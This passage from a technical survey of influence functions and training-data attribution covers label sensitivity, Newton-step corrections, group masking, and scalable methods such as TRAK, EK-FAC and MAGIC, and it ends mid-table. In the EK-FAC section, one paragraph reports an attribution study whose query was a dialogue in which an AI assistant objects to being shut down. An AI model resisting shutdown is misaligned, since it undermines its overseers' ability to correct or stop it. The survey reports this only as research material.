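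Some of the influence figures depend on arbitrary choices. For squared error, influence has an extra factor in the units of the label, so changing the units of the Friedman labels would change both $\alpha$ and $R^2$. But no choice of units could make $R^2$ high when $\rho$ is near zero, because $R^2$ can never exceed $\rho^2$. On MNIST, the sign of $\rho$ depends on whether a label change counts as more weight or less. Reversing that convention makes the correlation positive, but $R^2$ stays negative in every run.

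None of these tests changed a point's weight, so the negative scores do not mean that influence fails to estimate the effect of such a change. The results for label sensitivity are strong evidence that the first-order formula works under favourable conditions. The networks were small and smooth, training included a penalty on the parameters, and both training and refitting continued until the gradient was almost zero. The classifier tests moved at most 0.3 of a label from one class to another, so they do not cover completely flipped labels.

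On HIGGS, after a setup of under five minutes, the method computed a prediction's sensitivity to all million labels in under 0.2 seconds on one graphics card, whereas refitting would have taken a million runs.

### What if the most expensive houses had cost more?

A data set of California house prices lists the median house value in each of 20,640 small census areas, but records every value above \$500,000 as \$500,001, which affects 965 areas. Someone using a model trained on these data might want to use label sensitivity to estimate how its predictions would change if the capped values had been higher.

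Geertsema and Geertsema trained a small network on three quarters of the areas and kept 5,160 for testing. If every capped label $y_j$ rises by a fraction $\kappa$, the estimated shift in the prediction at $x_0$ is

$$\sum_{j\ \text{capped}} S_j(x_0)\,\kappa\,y_j.$$

Using influence instead of label sensitivity multiplies each term by the point's residual. The table compares both estimates with a refitted network. Each row shows one change to the labels, so $R^2$ here measures accuracy across the 5,160 test areas.

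| Increase in capped values | Label sensitivity $R^2$ | Influence $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.000 | 0.213 |
| 10% | 0.996 | 0.215 |
| 20% | 0.994 | 0.237 |
| 50% | 0.977 | 0.274 |

Label sensitivity stayed accurate even when hundreds of labels increased by 50%. For the 20% increase, refitting changed predictions mainly around the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and label sensitivity reproduced this pattern. Influence estimated a smaller change spread along the coast and missed most of the change in the areas where predictions changed most.

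Influence did better here than in the random tests, with correlations of about 0.5. This is probably because models tend to underestimate the largest labels. Most of the capped points would then have positive residuals, and fewer of their contributions would have the wrong sign.

The sum can also explain individual predictions, since each term is one capped area's contribution to the shift. The increases need not be equal, so an analyst with better estimates for some areas could use those instead. The result describes what this model would predict under assumed prices and does not recover the real prices above the cap.

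### Reading a ranking of helpful and harmful points

Influence on the test loss is the right score for finding which training points made a prediction better or worse. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that, under Koh and Liang's sign convention, a positive score marks a harmful point, because giving it more weight would raise the test loss, and a negative score marks a helpful one.

For the losses in the table above, and up to the factor $n$, the score is

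$$-\,r_0\,r_j\,S_j(x_0),$$

where $r_0$ is the test point's own residual. "Helpful" and "harmful" therefore depend on the test label. In the five-point example, the point at 10 is the most harmful one if the true value at 6 is 6. If the true value is 3, every sign reverses and the same point becomes the most helpful. The factor $r_0$ also makes scores hard to compare between test points, since all of them are small for a test point that the model predicts well.

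Some training points will almost always appear harmful, even in perfect data. If training used no penalty and reached a stationary point, the scores for any test point sum to zero, because doubling the weight on every training point would leave the trained parameters unchanged. The last column of the five-point table shows this. A harmful score alone is therefore not a reason to suspect a wrong label.

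Zhu and Cangelosi's examples fit this reading. For a photograph of a samosa, the most helpful training images were other samosas, and the harmful ones included gyoza and apple pie. The harmful images may well be correctly labelled, and are harmful because they look like samosas but belong to other classes.

However, helpful training points need not resemble the test point. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both correctly identified a photograph of a fish. For the classifier that compared raw pixels, nearby fish were mostly helpful and dogs mostly harmful. For the other, a neural network, some of the most helpful training images were dogs. A ranking describes how one model uses the data, so it can differ for another model that makes the same prediction.

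Koh and Liang's hospital example shows how to use both the size and the sign of an influence score. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted. The data included 24 children under 10, of whom 3 were readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who were not readmitted, which left 3 readmissions among 4 children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The problem could not be seen from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 input variables had larger coefficients than the one marking a child.

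For a misclassified test child, the four children left in the training data had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next patient's. The child who was not readmitted was strongly helpful, and the three who were readmitted were strongly harmful. All four records were correct. The ranking showed that the model was relying on very few children, but the cause was the 20 missing records, which the ranking could not include.

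## Correcting the estimate when points are removed

Influence functions usually understate the effect of removing a training point. In the five-point example, the first-order estimate is that removing the point at $x = 10$ raises the prediction there by $0.92 \times 0.4 = 0.37$, but refitting the line without the point raises it by 4.6.

The reason is that the effect accelerates as the weight falls. If we take away a fraction $t$ of the point's weight, its fitted value changes by

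$$-\frac{t\,h_i\,r_i}{1 - t\,h_i}.$$

Removing half the point's weight raises the prediction by 0.34, removing 90% raises it by 1.9, and removing all of it raises it by 4.6. Most of the resistance to moving the line at $x = 10$ comes from the point itself, so the resistance falls as the weight is removed. An influence function misses this because it extrapolates from the initial rate of change. At $t = 1$, the formula becomes the deletion formula, which divides the first-order estimate by $1 - h_i = 0.08$ and gives the exact change.

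### The Newton step

Nonlinear models have no exact deletion formula, but one step of Newton's method makes a similar correction. Suppose we remove a set $T$ of training points. The new parameters minimise the loss on the points that remain, plus any penalty. We can approximate them in three steps:

1. The gradient of the full loss is zero at $\hat\theta$, so the gradient of the remaining loss there is $-\sum_{i\in T}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$.
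2. The Hessian of the remaining loss is $H_{-T} = H - \sum_{i\in T}\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)$.
3. Jumping to the minimum of the quadratic with this gradient and Hessian gives
$$\hat\theta_{\text{Newton}} = \hat\theta + H_{-T}^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The influence estimate is the Newton step with $H$ in place of $H_{-T}$. In linear regression the loss is quadratic, so the Newton step gives the refitted parameters exactly.

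For a single point, the correction is often just a number. In linear and logistic regression, the point's contribution to the Hessian is $w_i x_i x_i^\top$, where $w_i$ is 1 for half the squared error and $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ for the logistic loss. Let $h_i = w_i x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$. Then

$$(H - w_i x_i x_i^\top)\,H^{-1}x_i = x_i - h_i x_i = (1-h_i)\,x_i,$$

and therefore $(H - w_i x_i x_i^\top)^{-1}x_i = H^{-1}x_i/(1-h_i)$. The loss gradient is a multiple of $x_i$, so the Newton step is the influence estimate divided by $1-h_i$. For logistic regression, this $h_i$ is Pregibon's weighted leverage, with any penalty included in $H$.

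The three-point logistic regression with inputs 1, 2 and 12 and labels 0, 1 and 1 shows that this can work well or fail badly. Its fitted parameter is 0.463. The table compares the two estimates of the new parameter with the refitted value.

| Input removed | Leverage | Influence estimate | Newton step | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.34 | 0.434 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.109 | -0.256 | 0.251 |

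When we remove the input 12, the Newton step is almost exact. When we remove the input 2, both estimates overshoot, the Newton step by much more. The Newton step subtracts the removed point's curvature but assumes that the curvature from the other points stays the same. In this case, the curvature of the remaining loss rises from 0.8 at the old parameter to 6.7 at the new one, because the model's prediction for the input 12 becomes less certain as the parameter falls. So influence functions do not always understate the effect of removing a point, and dividing by $1-h_i$ does not always improve the estimate.

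### Rescaled influence functions

The Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every set of points that we might remove. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, avoid this by computing a Newton step for each point separately and adding the results. For logistic regression, this gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rescaled}} = \hat\theta + \sum_{i\in T}\frac{H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)}{1-h_i}.$$

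The estimate now uses the same inverse Hessian for every set of removed points. Because a group's score is still the sum of its points' scores, an analyst can find the group with the largest predicted effect by sorting the points. The same algebra works for a single-output neural network when the Gauss-Newton matrix is used, since each point then contributes $w_i g_i g_i^\top$ to that matrix, but the published tests cover only logistic regression.

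Those tests used five two-class problems: dogs and fish, cats and dogs, trucks and cars, natural and artificial sounds, and spam email. For the images and sounds, a pretrained network with frozen weights turned each example into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Rubinstein and Hopkins trained a logistic regression on the embeddings. For the emails, they used word counts. The models had 512 to 3,294 parameters and were trained on 1,600 to 9,600 points with only mild regularisation.

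They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points at a time. Some groups were random, some consisted of similar examples, and some came from the points with the largest influence scores. After refitting without each group, they measured the changes in test predictions, test loss and the loss on the original training set. Rescaled influence closely matched both the Newton step and the refitted model in almost every case, while ordinary influence usually underestimated the changes. Rescaled influence was least accurate on the sound data set.

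These results help explain why influence tends to rank groups correctly while underestimating their effects, as Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang found in 2019. If all the points have similar leverage, the factor $1/(1-h_i)$ is about the same for all of them, so leaving it out changes the size of the estimates but not their order. If the leverages differ, the order can change too. On the cats and dogs data, ordinary influence ranked some groups wrongly, but rescaled influence did not.

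The advantage of rescaled influence over ordinary influence depends on how much one point can contribute to the Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained on progressively smaller samples of film reviews, keeping the number of parameters at 512. The two methods agreed when there were many reviews per parameter. As that ratio fell, ordinary influence became inaccurate, and the rescaled version was much more accurate, though imperfect. Regularisation has the opposite effect to a small sample, because a strong penalty dominates the Hessian and removing points hardly changes it. On the dog and fish data, ordinary influence was accurate only under a strong penalty.

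In a last test, they added a wrongly labelled test image to the truck and car data, such as a car labelled "truck", and retrained. They then estimated how much removing that image would change the model's logit for it. Ordinary influence tended to understate the change, and rescaled influence came much closer. The difference matters for finding label errors because a flexible model can closely fit a wrong label, which leaves a small residual and a high leverage. But they measured only the size of a known error's effect, and did not check whether the error would stand out in a ranking of all the training points.

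### How quickly the errors grow

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) work out how the errors depend on the number of training points $n$, the number of parameters $p$ and the number of points removed $k$. They study logistic regression with independent Gaussian inputs, with $k$ and $p$ both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. The table gives distances between parameter vectors, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

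| Points removed | Newton step to refitted model | Influence to Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| Average over random groups | $kp/n^2$ | $(k^{3/2}p^{1/2} + k^{1/2}p^{3/2})/n^2$ |
| Worst possible group | $(kp + k^2)/n^2$ | $(k^2 + k^{1/2}p^{3/2})/n^2$ |

When one point is removed, the Newton step has an error of about $p/n^2$, and the influence estimate differs from the Newton step by about $p^{3/2}/n^2$, which is $\sqrt p$ times larger. With 100 parameters and a million training points, these values are $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-9}$, so nearly all of the influence estimate's error comes from using a Hessian that still includes the removed point.

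Removing one point moves the parameters by roughly $\sqrt p/n$, or $10^{-5}$ here. Influence is off by about 0.01% of that change, and the Newton step by about 0.001%. The relative error of influence is about $p/n$, the average leverage. The theorem therefore explains why the Newton step is more accurate, but in a setting where both methods are accurate enough. The correction is most useful when $p$ is close to $n$. The theorem does not cover that case, although Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar rates there for random groups.

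They also found that rescaled influence needs a second correction for large random groups. Removing $k$ random points multiplies the Hessian by about $(n-k)/n$, but adding up single-point Newton steps doesn't account for this combined effect. Multiplying the sum by $n/(n-k)$ corrects for it. In tests on simulated data and film reviews, this doubly rescaled version was about as accurate as the Newton step, and both were clearly more accurate than the other two methods when many points were removed at random.

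Earlier guarantees for the Newton step required the loss to curve upwards by at least a fixed amount at all parameter values, but the logistic loss becomes almost flat when the parameters are large. The guarantee in the 2026 paper requires enough curvature only near the end of the Newton step, and a Hessian that changes slowly along the way. Removing the input 2 in the three-point example fails this test.

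These accuracy results are for convex models. For a nonconvex loss, the theorem can still show that the loss on the remaining points has a local minimum close to the Newton step, but retraining a neural network might reach a different minimum.

### Error times variance in deep networks

Nickl and colleagues derive a related formula, the memory perturbation equation, from Bayesian statistics. In a Bayesian model, the posterior is the probability distribution of the parameters given the data. It is a product of a prior and one factor for each training point, so removing a point means dividing by its factor. If all the factors belong to a suitable family, such as Gaussians, this division amounts to subtracting the few numbers that describe the factor from those that describe the posterior.

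For linear regression the result is exact:

$$\hat y_{(i)} - \hat y_i = v_{(i)}\,e_i,$$

where $e_i = \hat y_i - y_i$ is the prediction error and $v_{(i)}$ is the variance of the prediction at $x_i$ when the model is fitted without point $i$, divided by the noise variance. Without a penalty, $v_{(i)} = h_i/(1-h_i)$. For the point at $x = 10$, this is 11.5, and $11.5 \times 0.4 = 4.6$.

To extend this to deep networks, Nickl and colleagues approximate the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the current parameters. The estimated change in the network's output when we remove point $i$ is then

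$$g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i \times e_i,$$

again a variance times an error. For a two-class classifier, $e_i$ is the predicted probability minus the label, and the formula gives the change in the logit. The formula shows why a point matters: the network predicts it badly, is uncertain about it, or both.

However, to save computation, the deep-network version uses the variance from the full model instead of the variance without the point. In the five-point example, this replaces 11.5 with 0.92, and the estimate falls back to 0.37. This version therefore explains influence but does not correct it for removal. Dividing by $1-h_i$ would restore the correction, at least for the linearised network.

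The equation's main practical advantage is that it also applies before training has finished. Each training algorithm has its own sensitivity measure, in which the matrix that scales the algorithm's steps replaces $H^{-1}$. Plain stochastic gradient descent uses no such matrix, so its measure is the point's loss gradient.

Nickl and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining on three image data sets, each with a different network. The estimates ranked the training points in roughly the same order as retraining did, and a small fraction of the points accounted for most of the large changes. They also removed whole classes from a data set of clothing photographs. The estimated loss on the removed class correlated well with the retrained network's test loss, with shirts and pullovers ranked highest and bags and trousers lowest. But the estimate used the gradient of a single image in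 place of the summed gradient of the class, so it supports the ranking of the classes but is weak evidence for the size of the effects.

### When there are about as many parameters as points

Classical theory assumes that the number of training points $n$ is far larger than the number of parameters $p$. A point's influence then converges to a value that depends only on the point itself. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, studies the case where $n$ and $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio. The models are linear in their parameters, with a convex loss, a penalty and Gaussian inputs. Cui defines a point's influence as $n$ times the squared distance that the parameters move when we remove the point.

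In this setting, a point's influence depends on all the other training points, but the distribution of influence over the training set is still predictable, and Cui derives equations for it. The derivation starts by approximating the effect of leaving out one point, using the Hessian without that point, as the Newton step does.

The result is simplest for least squares, where the influences follow the distribution of a squared Gaussian variable multiplied by a constant proportional to the model's test error. With Gaussian inputs, every point has nearly the same leverage, so the differences in influence come almost entirely from the residuals. If there are two training points per parameter and no penalty, the leverage is about 0.5, and an ordinary influence function underestimates each removal's effect by about half but ranks the points almost correctly.

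For logistic regression, also with two points per parameter, most points have little influence and a few have much more. Average influence falls with distance from the decision boundary, where the classifier gives both classes equal probability. But among points at the same distance, a large group has low influence, and a small group, which the model misclassifies, has high influence. Distance from the boundary is therefore a rough guide to influence when the labels are unknown, but a poor substitute for the influence itself when they are known.

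Cui added artificial training points to a classifier built on a network's features, measured the change in test error, and saw a similar pattern for handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The theory does not cover networks trained end to end or removing groups of points.

### Masking by a second copy

Similar points can mask each other's influence, as happened in the five-point example with a second copy of the point $(10, 5)$. With both copies in the data, the line predicts 5.21 at $x = 10$ and each copy has a leverage of 0.48. Removing one copy raises the prediction by only 0.19, but removing both raises it by 4.79, which is 25 times as much.

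Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show where the 25 comes from. For $c$ identical copies with leverage $h$ each, the effect of removing all of them is

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. Here $c = 2$ and $h = 0.479$, so the denominator is only 0.042.

A more general formula covers any group in linear regression. Let $r_T$ be the residuals of the removed points, $s$ the sensitivities of a prediction to their labels, and $M$ the block of the hat matrix with entries $h_{ij}$ for the removed points. Removing the group changes the prediction by exactly

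$$-\,s^\top (I - M)^{-1} r_T.$$

An equivalent formula in *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) also covers penalized regression. Ordinary influence replaces $(I-M)^{-1}$ with the identity matrix. Rescaled influence keeps only the diagonal of $M$, which holds the leverages, while the Newton step keeps the whole matrix. The off-diagonal entries are the cross-leverages, which measure how strongly one point's fitted value responds to another point's label. For two copies of the same point, the cross-leverages are as large as the leverages.

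| Points removed | Summed influence | Summed rescaled influence | Newton step and refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Both copies | 0.20 | 0.38 | 4.79 |

Rescaling corrects the estimate when one copy is removed but barely helps when both are. Rubinstein and Hopkins's 2025 guarantee for rescaled influence applies only to groups of at most $(1-h_{\max})/(2\delta)$ points, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest leverage and $\delta$ is the largest cross-leverage in absolute value. With the two copies, this limit is 0.54, so the guarantee does not cover removing the pair, or even one point.

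Interactions can also make a group's effect smaller than the sum of its points' individual effects. In the original five-point example, the line predicts 6.20 at a new input of 12. Removing only the point at 4 lowers this to 5.95, and removing only the point at 2 lowers it to 6.17. Removing both gives 5.96, so removing the point at 2 after the point at 4 slightly raises the prediction. This happens because removing the point at 4 moves the line down, which changes the residual of the point at 2 from -0.2 to 0.05. Hu and colleagues call this effect cancellation and the opposite effect amplification.

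### Finding an influential group

Testing whether a few points determine a result requires finding the group with the largest combined effect, which ranking points by their individual scores can miss. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every group of 10 among 100 points would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group.

A better shortcut is to remove the highest-scoring point, recompute the scores and repeat. This works for the duplicated point if we score by the change in the prediction at $x = 10$. One copy ranks first, and once we remove it, the other copy's effect jumps to 4.6. Hu and colleagues found that recomputing also helped on real data, including with neural networks. But the method cannot undo an early choice. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which the most influential single point is not in the most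 influential group of three.

For a single regression coefficient, they found a fast method that avoids this problem. After adjusting the input and the label for all the other inputs, the change in the coefficient from removing a set $T$ is

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-T} = \frac{\sum_{i\in T}\tilde x_i \tilde r_i}{\sum_{i\notin T}\tilde x_i^2},$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the adjusted input and $\tilde r_i$ is the residual. A group can have a large effect by making the numerator large or the denominator small. The search starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest possible ratio, picks the $k$ points with the highest values of $\tilde x_i\tilde r_i + \eta\,\tilde x_i^2$, sets $\eta$ to the ratio for those points, and repeats until the choice stops changing. The result is the best group of size $k$ for this ratio.

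The guarantee holds with the adjustment fixed. In the example with two copies, searching for the pair whose removal raises the slope the most (which requires reversing the sign of the residuals) correctly finds the copies. But removing them raises the slope by only 0.07 if we keep the original adjustment for the intercept, compared with 0.625 if we refit the whole line. Refitting the complete model without the group that the search finds is therefore worthwhile.

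### What a summed group score hides

The usual influence estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) traces this sum to two linear approximations, one for how the parameters change with the weights on the training points and one for how the prediction changes with the parameters. A sum near zero could mean that no member matters much, or that large effects in opposite directions cancel.

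*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measures this hidden variation with a form of Bregman information. For a given prediction or loss, this measure is half the variance of the members' influence scores. In tests on three models, groups with more variation tended to have larger errors in their summed estimates.

They also propose a correction that divides the group into clusters of points with similar gradients, adds up the influence within each cluster, and multiplies each cluster's parameter change by its own weight. The weights minimise a quadratic approximation to the loss that accounts for the curvature lost when the group is removed. If the parameters could move in any direction, minimising this approximation would give a Newton step with a Gauss-Newton matrix. Allowing only one or two directions leaves only one or two unknowns.

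Choi and colleagues tested the method on random groups, using the change in loss on 100 test examples. The table gives the median $R^2$ with one weight for the whole group and with separate weights for two clusters. Summed influence had a lower median $R^2$ than either on all three models.

| Model | Share of data removed | One weight | Two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
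| Small network, handwritten digits | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The correction was compared with the proximal Bregman response function, not with retrained models. This function starts from the trained network and reduces the group's weight while penalising changes to the network's outputs and parameters. The high scores show that the correction predicts this restricted response well, but retraining could give a different answer.

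Random groups are also unlikely to contain the kind of masking that two copies of a point produce. The two copies have identical influence scores, so their variance is zero, yet the summed estimate is too small by a factor of 24. Low variance within a group therefore does not guarantee an accurate sum. The correction handles this case with a single weight, because both copies move the parameters in the same direction. The weight is $1/(1-2h) = 24$, which turns the summed estimate of 0.20 into the true change of 4.79.

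## Computing influence in large neural networks

Every influence formula so far contains an inverse Hessian, which is impractical to compute directly for a network of ordinary size. With 10 million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{14}$ entries. At four bytes each, they take up 400 terabytes, compared with 40 megabytes for a single gradient. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $10^{21}$ operations, or about four months on a processor that performs $10^{14}$ per second.

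Influence requires only products with the inverse, not the inverse itself. Let $q$ be the gradient of the prediction or loss that we want to explain. To first order, removing training point $j$ changes that quantity by

$$s_j = q^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j.$$

Because $H$ is symmetric, we can compute $H^{-1}q$ once and take its inner product with every training gradient. A damped Gauss-Newton matrix $G + \lambda I$ usually replaces $H$. The methods below differ mainly in how they approximate the inverse, and they are ordered roughly by how much computation they require.

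The five-point regression provides a quick test for an approximation. Raising the label at $x = 10$ by one unit tilts the line and lowers the prediction at $x = 1$ by 0.16. The approximation should at least get the sign of this label sensitivity right.

### Gradient dot products

The option that takes the least compute replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and scores each point by $q^\top\nabla\ell_j$. This discards all curvature. It fails the five-point test because the output gradients at inputs 1 and 10 are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 10)$, with a dot product of 11, so raising the label at 10 appears to raise the prediction at 1.

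Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, justify dot products differently. Their method, TracIn, adds up reductions in the test loss during training. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on training point $j$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell_j$, which lowers the loss $\ell_0$ at a test point by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell_0^\top\nabla\ell_j$. Adding this up over every step that used the point would mean replaying the whole training run, so they use a few saved checkpoints $\theta_c$ instead:

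$$\sum_c \eta_c\,\nabla\ell_0(\theta_c)^\top\nabla\ell_j(\theta_c).$$

On a small digit classifier, the first-order estimates for individual steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. The choice of checkpoints matters more than the error in these estimates. Gradients are small late in training, and a single checkpoint from the middle matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did.

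TracIn's sum ignores how later training steps would have compensated if a point had been missing, so it does not estimate the effect of removing that point. If a point appears twice, removing one copy may change very little, but TracIn still credits both copies, which Garima and colleagues consider an advantage. TracIn suits a first pass over a large data set if the checkpoints were saved, but published models often come with only the final one.

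### Random projection

Shrinking the gradients makes it possible to keep some curvature. The method TRAK multiplies each output gradient $g_j$ by a random matrix with $k$ rows and treats the results, $\phi_j$, as the inputs to a logistic regression. Its score is

$$\phi_0^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_j\,r_j,$$

where $\Phi$ has one projected gradient per row and $r_j$ is one minus the predicted probability of the correct class. The score estimates what the point adds to the output, so its sign is the opposite of $s_j$. With 10 million parameters and $k = 4{,}096$, the gradients of 50,000 training points shrink from 2 terabytes to 0.8 gigabytes, and the matrix to invert takes up 67 megabytes.

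The exact Newton step for logistic regression also contains the weights $\pi_j(1-\pi_j)$ and a leverage correction. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that TRAK's developers left both out because they found that neither improved the scores' predictions.

The projection loses information too. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, projecting from $d$ dimensions to $k$ shrinks a point's influence on itself to about $k/d$ of its original value, while the upper bound on its influence on an unrelated point shrinks only to about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ is too small, the relevant points therefore can't be distinguished from the rest. Preserving the ranking requires $k$ to be much larger than $d/\|\beta^*\|^2$, where $\beta^*$ is the vector of true coefficients.

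In practice, a larger $k$ can make the scores less accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs when models are retrained on random subsets of the data. In the experiments in *TRAK* (2023), the LDS rose with $k$ to a peak and then fell, possibly because a small projection also acts as regularisation. Averaging the scores over more trained models moved the peak to a larger $k$. TRAK is convenient for a classifier with many predictions to explain, since we can store and reuse the projected gradients.

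### Leading eigenvectors

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, choose the directions to keep instead of drawing them at random. They use Arnoldi iteration, which multiplies a random vector by the Hessian again and again and makes each result perpendicular to the earlier ones. Automatic differentiation can compute these products without forming the Hessian. After about 200 products, a small matrix describing how the Hessian acts on these vectors gives its largest eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and their eigenvectors $u_k$. The score uses the top $m$ of them:

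$$\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{(u_k^\top q)(u_k^\top\nabla\ell_j)}{\lambda_k}.$$

The iteration runs once per model, and explaining each prediction then takes little computation. Schioppa and colleagues report that this method was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than solving for each point iteratively, and they applied it to models with up to 300 million parameters.

The method discards directions in which the loss curves only slightly, but errors in those directions can still change the computed influence substantially. Influence is the inner product of the parameter change with a gradient, and the effect of an error of $\varepsilon$ in the parameter change on that product does not depend on the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. Schioppa and colleagues argue that these errors matter little because they add only $\varepsilon^2\lambda_k/2$ to the quadratic objective that defines the parameter change, but this does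 not bound the error in influence. In the five-point test, where the eigenvalues are 133 and 1.9, keeping only the larger one gives a sensitivity of +0.09 instead of -0.16.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* confirms the problem for classifiers of digits and clothing, where restricting influence to high-curvature directions clearly lowered the LDS. Leaving out some directions may still be reasonable, because noise in the estimated Hessian affects the variance in proportion to $1/\lambda_k^2$. Arnoldi projection is therefore most useful for repeated searches where a rough ranking is enough.

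### Kronecker factors

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps all the directions but assumes that the curvature has a simple structure. It ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block of the Gauss-Newton matrix per layer. If a layer has input activations $a$, and $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to its outputs, the gradient for its weights is the matrix $\delta a^\top$. K-FAC treats $a$ and $\delta$ as independent, so the block becomes a Kronecker product of two small matrices:

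$$G_\ell \approx n\,(A \otimes S), \qquad A = \mathbb E[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top].$$

Applying the inverse to a gradient matrix $V$ then only requires computing $S^{-1}VA^{-1}/n$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block would need 4 terabytes of memory, while $A$ and $S$ together need 8 megabytes.

The independence assumption can make K-FAC's estimate of the curvature too low or too high. Suppose that $a$ and $\delta$ for one weight are both 1 on the same half of the examples and 0 on the other half. The average squared gradient is 0.5, but K-FAC multiplies two averages of 0.5 and gets 0.25. If $\delta$ is instead 1 only on the half where $a$ is 0, the true value is 0 and K-FAC still gives 0.25. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, corrects the amount of curvature by measuring the average squared gradient along each of K-FAC's eigenvectors,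 but it does not correct the eigenvectors themselves.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It was about as accurate as an iterative solver and required far less computation. They reduced computation further by filtering the training text for likely candidates and by using each pass over the training gradients for dozens of queries. They analyzed only the multilayer perceptron layers and searched only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some influential passages.

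One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages mostly shared short strings of words with the dialogue. For the largest model, the most influential passages shared few words with the dialogue but had a related theme, such as a person struggling to survive in a desert.

EK-FAC suits large networks built mainly from linear layers, because the same fit can be reused for every query. Convolutional layers require further assumptions, and the estimates for them tend to be worse.

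### Iterative solves

An iterative solver makes none of these structural assumptions. LiSSA, which Koh and Liang used, starts from a vector $v_0$ and repeats the update

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)v_t - q\big],$$

usually estimating $G$ from a small random batch each time. With a small enough step size $\alpha$, $v_t$ approaches $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}q$. This can take thousands of steps for each query, and the result is sensitive to the step size.

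Stopping early, after $T$ steps, has nearly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha T)$ to the damping, and it mostly affects low-curvature directions. In the five-point test, starting from zero with $\alpha = 0.007$ and no damping gives a sensitivity of +0.06 after 10 steps, -0.09 after 100 and -0.16 after 500.

A better starting approximation makes the solve much faster. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, an algorithm that multiplies the bracket in the update by the damped EK-FAC inverse. With a step size of 1 and a start at zero, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and further steps correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. It is a good choice when there are only a few predictions to explain and EK-FAC factors are already available.

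### Differentiating through the training run

All the methods so far except TracIn use only the finished network. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead differentiates the whole training run with respect to each training point's weight. It first fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the result depends only on those weights.

For plain gradient descent, the calculation starts with the query gradient at the final parameters, $a_T = q$, and works backwards:

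$$a_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,a_{t+1}, \qquad s_j = \sum_{t:\,j\in B_t}\eta_t\,a_{t+1}^\top\nabla\ell_j(\theta_t).$$

$B_t$ is the batch used at step $t$, and $H_t$ is the Hessian of its loss. The sum resembles TracIn's, except that $a_{t+1}$ accounts for every later training step. If each batch contained all the data, and $H_t$ and $\nabla\ell_j$ stayed constant, the sum would equal the result of an iterative solve stopped after the same number of steps as training.

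To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with everything else fixed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model trained on instruction data. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on the language model. These figures are not comparable with LDS values averaged over random initialisations, because MAGIC predicts the outcome of one particular run.

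MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training routines are not smooth, but small modifications often fix this. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that whether the estimates are valid depends on the training recipe. MAGIC therefore works best when the analyst plans for it before training.

The other obstacle is that each query requires a backward pass through training, which takes about as much compute as training itself. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this compute by using the linearity of differentiation, which lets one backward pass compute the influences for any weighted combination of queries. They run $B$ such passes, each paired with a forward pass, and estimate every query's influences by projecting them onto the measured combinations.

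MAGE and SPELL are two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to recover the influence values as accurately as possible overall, which favours queries with large influences. SPELL weights all queries about equally, which improves the average LDS. The table shows results for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data.

| Method | Passes | LDS, ResNet-9 | LDS, 92-million-parameter language model |
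|---|---|---|---|
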